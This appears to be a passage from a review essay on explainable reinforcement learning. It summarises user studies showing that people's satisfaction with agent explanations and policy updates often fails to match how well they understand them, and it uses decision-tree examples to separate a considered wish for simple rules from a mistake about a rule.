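In a second experiment, with 60 people, the system chose the form for each junction. One version followed only the person's stated preferences. Another balanced them against the person's record of mistakes:

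$$d_B = \lambda\, d_P + (1-\lambda)\, d_T$$

Each $d$ lists the probabilities of showing the three forms. $d_P$ is based on the person's likes and dislikes, and $d_T$ on how often they made mistakes with each form. The weight $\lambda$ is high when a neural network predicts that the person will take the right turn and low when it predicts a mistake. Suppose $d_P$ gives sentences a probability of 80% and $d_T$ gives them 30%. The system then shows a sentence 75% of the time if $\lambda = 0.9$ and 35% of the time if $\lambda = 0.1$.

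People accepted more wrong suggestions and took longer routes when the system followed only their preferences. They gave that version more positive feedback while driving, but afterwards they seemed to think it suited their preferences less well than the balanced version. A preference stated at one junction may therefore differ from the same person's judgment of the whole trip. However, the balanced version requires data on the correct turn at every junction, and systems that ask people for feedback often lack correct answers of this kind.

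### Experience and first impressions

On the highway, the modified text improved predictions more, relative to the tree and the program, for people with little computer science experience than for people with more. Tambwekar and Gombolay don't give separate scores for beginners, so the text may have helped them more than the tree did or only trailed it by less. More experienced people also saw less advantage in text over the program when they rated usefulness, ease of use and attitude. Only 46 participants reported any computer science experience, about a dozen per form if they were evenly spread.

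Whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners made no significant difference. Some participants didn't use what they received. One said they learned better visually and relied on the video instead of the text, and another said the program made them doubt their first answer.

People who had watched the car succeed had a more positive attitude toward the agent than those who had watched it crash. Which video they watched did not significantly affect their other ratings or predictions, although the effect on trust was unclear because the data did not suit the statistical test. Both videos showed the same policy, so the attitude ratings partly reflected luck in how one drive ended, which the regret model assumes people ignore.

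### Judging whether an update helped

People can predict a car's next move without judging whether it is right. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked people to make that judgement about an agent after giving it feedback. The agent moves around a grid, earning 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and losing 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for each step. The participants knew these values, so the experiment tested their judgement rather than their personal preferences.

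In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent on one board and corrected actions they disagreed with. The system then picked the policy that agreed best with all their corrections so far, from a small set of policies trained in advance. Participants decided whether to accept the new policy or keep the old one, and the instructions warned them that an update could make the agent worse. The 280 people in the analysis belonged to four groups:

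| Group | People | What they saw before deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 69 | Only a notice of the update, which took effect automatically |
| Same board | 62 | Both policies on the board they had just corrected |
| Random board | 76 | Both policies on a randomly chosen board |
| Contrast board | 73 | Both policies on the board where their scores differed most |

An update that helps on one board can do harm on others. In an invented example, the old policy avoids lava and walks to the exit in ten steps. A participant sees a blue ball behind a strip of lava and corrects the agent so that it fetches the ball. The new policy crosses one lava tile for any ball and takes twelve steps.

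| Board | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ball behind lava | −1.0 | 4 − 3 − 1.2 = −0.2 |
| Green ball behind lava | −1.0 | 2 − 3 − 1.2 = −2.2 |
| Average | −1.0 | −1.2 |

Someone who sees only the first board would sensibly accept the update, although it lowers the average score. Solomon and colleagues therefore measured accuracy both on the corrected board and on the average of 18 boards.

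| Type of update | Accuracy measured on | Same board | Contrast board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Harmful | 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

When an update was harmful overall, people who saw it on the same board accepted it more than half the time. Such updates were common, as the new policy improved the average score in only 65% of comparisons in the control group. Across all updates, the contrast group was also the most accurate on the 18-board measure. The exact p-values warrant some caution because the tests appear to have counted every judgement separately, although each person made several.

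People's ratings of the explanations did not match these results. Average satisfaction was 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for the contrast board and 4.61 for the random board, with no significant differences. The same-board group gave the highest ratings for being able to see how their feedback had changed the agent. They were probably right, but people can see the effect of a correction without knowing whether it helps elsewhere.

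Finally, participants chose whether to play for their bonus themselves or let the agent play for them. The contrast group was the only one in which people who chose the agent had significantly better agents than people who didn't. This suggests that this group was better at judging when to rely on the agent.

Solomon and colleagues found the contrast board by scoring both policies with the true reward. This limits its practical use, because a system with access to the true reward could identify the better policy without asking anyone. When the reward is unknown, a system could instead show people situations in which the two policies act most differently, but some of those differences might not matter.

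### Confidence without understanding

Other recent studies compare people's opinions of an explanation with how well they can use it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to pursue four goals in the game Ms. Pacman, one of which was to lose a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

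| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but their answers based on it were little more accurate than guesses. When they were very confident in those answers, they were right 21% of the time. The expected rewards had the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy, mostly because negative rewards revealed the goal of losing a life. With the highlighted images, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People assumed that the network looked at things for the same reasons a human player would, much as importance maps for Pong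 suggested that agents were watching the ball.

People can also be satisfied with plausible explanations that don't describe the agent. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had a language model explain the moves of a simulated rescue worker to 29 participants. Some explanations used the path through a decision tree distilled from the agent's policy, and others used examples of its behaviour. The odds of correctly predicting the agent's next move were 14 times as high with the tree-based explanations, but participants did not significantly prefer them. In interviews, some said the example-based explanations didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked them at least as much, because they could have been true of a different agent. Participants also couldn't reliably spot false statements in the explanations.

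Written explanations can increase people's confidence without measurably improving their accuracy. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), 75.5% of 192 participants thought that a written summary gave a better understanding of an agent than a video summary. People with written summaries were not significantly better at picking out the agent described, but they were significantly more confident for one of the three agents.

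Familiarity may also affect which explanations people prefer. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compares two kinds of summary of how a team of robots divides its work. Twenty people answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly with the paper's new summaries and 3.1 with flowcharts. They learned their scores before rating the summaries, yet rated the new kind significantly higher only for completeness. The researchers suspect that people liked the flowcharts' familiar look.

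People can rate an empty explanation about as highly as a useful one. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compares actionable explanations with placebic ones, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful. The actionable ones raised people's scores, but survey ratings did not differ significantly between actionable, placebic and no explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) similarly reports only a weak correlation between satisfaction and test results.

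However, people's opinions of their own understanding are not always wrong. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who felt they understood their code did better on questions about it. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of ten people, most understood a display of their diabetes risk better than they thought. In the second experiment of the robot team study, people scored higher with the new explanations and rated them higher on all seven scales. Preference and understanding agree often enough that a system can't just do the opposite of what people like, so it has to test what they understand.

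### Liking a rule and believing it is right

None of these experiments asked people to choose between two sets of rules and then checked whether they had chosen the better one. The Overcooked study came closer because its participants rewrote rules and played with the result, but ratings of how usable the editor was can't show whether the edits were sound. The studies of explanations suggest that a person's choice between two trees can reflect several things.

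Suppose people compare tree A from the driving example, which brakes only at a red light, with a longer tree that also brakes when the brake lamps ahead are lit. Tree A is short and follows a familiar traffic rule, but it would drive into a car that has stopped at a green light. Three people each choose tree A 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, tree A's utility is 1 higher for all of them, but for different reasons:

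| Person | Value of having a short tree | How much better they think the longer tree drives | Chance of picking the shorter of two trees that drive identically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 95% |
| Carla | 0 | −1 | 50% |

Ben knows that the longer tree drives better and still wants the short one. Anna hasn't noticed the danger. Carla doesn't care about length but thinks that braking at a green light is a mistake. If PASTEL learned only from these comparisons, with tree size as an attribute, it would model all three as liking short trees equally. Its simulated users couldn't be wrong about a tree, as Carla is, because their preferences defined which tree was right.

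The last column shows how to tell the three apart. If two trees make the same decision in every state, a preference for the shorter one can't come from a belief that it drives better. A program can produce such pairs by adding tests that don't change any decision, although people may object to the pointless tests more than to the length.

### Wanting a simple rule anyway

One could reply that a preference for simple rules needs no correction. An engineer has to check the policy, a passenger wants to anticipate it, and somebody may have to explain it after an accident. They can reasonably accept slightly worse driving in return for rules they can audit. On this view, Ben's choice is legitimate, and a system that overrode it to get a higher score would be misaligned with what he wants.

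This is a good defence of Ben, but it doesn't cover Anna or Carla, whose choices rest on an oversight or a mistake. It also treats auditability as a matter of taste, when it depends partly on what people can do with a rule. The highway policy survey included statements of both taste and fact. Whether using an agent "would be a pleasant experience" is a matter of taste, but a prediction test can contradict the claim that it will "improve my performance". The modified text scored higher than the tree on perceived usefulness, the scale that included the performance claim, so a taste for pleasant reading doesn't fully explain the result.

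Several measurements could separate a considered wish for simplicity from a mistake about the rule:

| Measurement | Considered wish for simplicity | Mistake about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between trees with identical decisions | Prefers the shorter tree | May have no preference |
| Choose again after learning how often each tree crashes | Keeps the shorter tree | Often switches |
| Predict what each tree does in unfamiliar situations | Predicts the short tree's failures | Misses them |
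| Look for a fault that researchers have planted | Finds it more often in the shorter tree | Finds it no more often |

The fault-finding test applies only to people who want a short tree because they think it is easier to audit. Someone who just likes short rules could fail the test without being mistaken.

Researchers already use parts of this approach. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which people work out an agent's action from its readable policy and, in a separate task, rate their trust in agents shown in clips. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes a test with three image classifiers that make the same decisions on five images and differ only in the explanations shown. Participants must pick the classifier that is most accurate on new images. The same test would work with trees A and B. People would see both trees and the rush-hour footage, then say which tree would obey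 traffic lights better on an empty road, a question that has a correct answer regardless of which tree they like.

Telling people the crash rates is hard because someone has to measure them in the right conditions. In the rush-hour footage, the car ahead never brakes at a green light, so neither tree A nor the longer tree crashes. Anna would see equal crash rates and reasonably keep tree A, the shorter one.
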